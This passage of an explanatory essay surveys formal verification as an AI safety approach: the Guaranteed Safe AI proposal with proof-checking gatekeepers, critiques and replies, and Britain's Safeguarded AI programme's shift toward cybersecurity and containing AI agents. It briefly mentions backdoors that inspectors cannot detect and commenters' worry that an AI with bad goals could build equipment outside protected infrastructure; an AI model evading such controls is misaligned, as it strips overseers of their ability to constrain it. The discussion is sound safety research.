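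Obfuscation is in a weaker position because its leading construction, published in 2020 by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, relies partly on the assumption that a problem involving elliptic curves is hard to solve. If Valsorda's guess about the undisclosed weaknesses is right, that assumption may be false. It may also still hold, since the theorem requires only that the problem become infeasible as the numbers grow, and an attack could break today's key sizes even if it does.

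The backdoor and filtering results rule out certain defences on the assumption that some computational problems are hard. If those problems turned out to be easy, people who inspect AI systems would gain a tool, whereas in encryption a broken assumption helps the attacker.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, aims to protect the world itself. It calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of harm. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The AI is the adversary, but designers don't need to know its goals, because any action without a valid proof is blocked.

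Andrew Dickson objects, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain internal faults in the program, but it could not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a transistor in the computer would not fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the risk to software.

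Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving a new sequence harmless would require simulating a human body's response over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A full-body simulation would also need accurate starting data. By 2024, Google researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

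Steve Omohundro, who had proposed a similar programme with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers can design systems to make proofs about them possible, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. He wanted to protect software, computer chips and cryptography from attackers "in a specified class", and to let untrusted AI systems propose designs with proofs that a simple, trusted program could check. Another reader pointed out that the proposals addressed narrower questions than Dickson suggested, such as whether a DNA machine can make certain known pathogens.

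This is a good answer for the narrower goal. But one commenter noted that while a programmer can prove that a program resists attack by describing that program, proving that it will never harm anything else would require describing everything else, including undiscovered bugs in other people's databases. Another commenter said that an AI system with bad goals could build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems were potentially a huge problem and said that his long-term designs required all AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

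Supporters also hope to verify what a neural network has learned. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a FAR.AI talk, described extracting the method a small network had learned for adding numbers, rewriting it as ordinary code and proving that it works for all numbers. The speaker called this a toy example but thought it helped the case for banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, liked the idea of using AI to write verified software but denied that it could replace work on the safety of general AI systems.

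Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding this idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded. The programme's original plan, in early 2024, was to show that AI could control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs.

In November 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million plan to train specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for uses in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

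Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, revised the plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on tools for writing proofs and on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027. Eight cybersecurity projects now have funding, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call, open in December 2026, is for software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then try to break the software.

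There is good evidence that this part can work. In an earlier American programme, attackers spent a long time trying to break into a helicopter's computers but failed to breach the verified components. One of these, the seL4 microkernel, has about 8,700 lines of code, so Brooks was too pessimistic when he doubted that anyone could prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. But engineers can describe the methods and aims of people trying to break into a computer. The later programme has moved towards problems with a clear adversary model and away from its original problem of stating in advance what a powerful AI must not do to the world.

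Some of the original difficulty remains even in cybersecurity. As AI writes more of the proofs, people have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects AI agents to help with this without anyone having to trust them blindly, but lists the extent of that help as an open question because it depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are.
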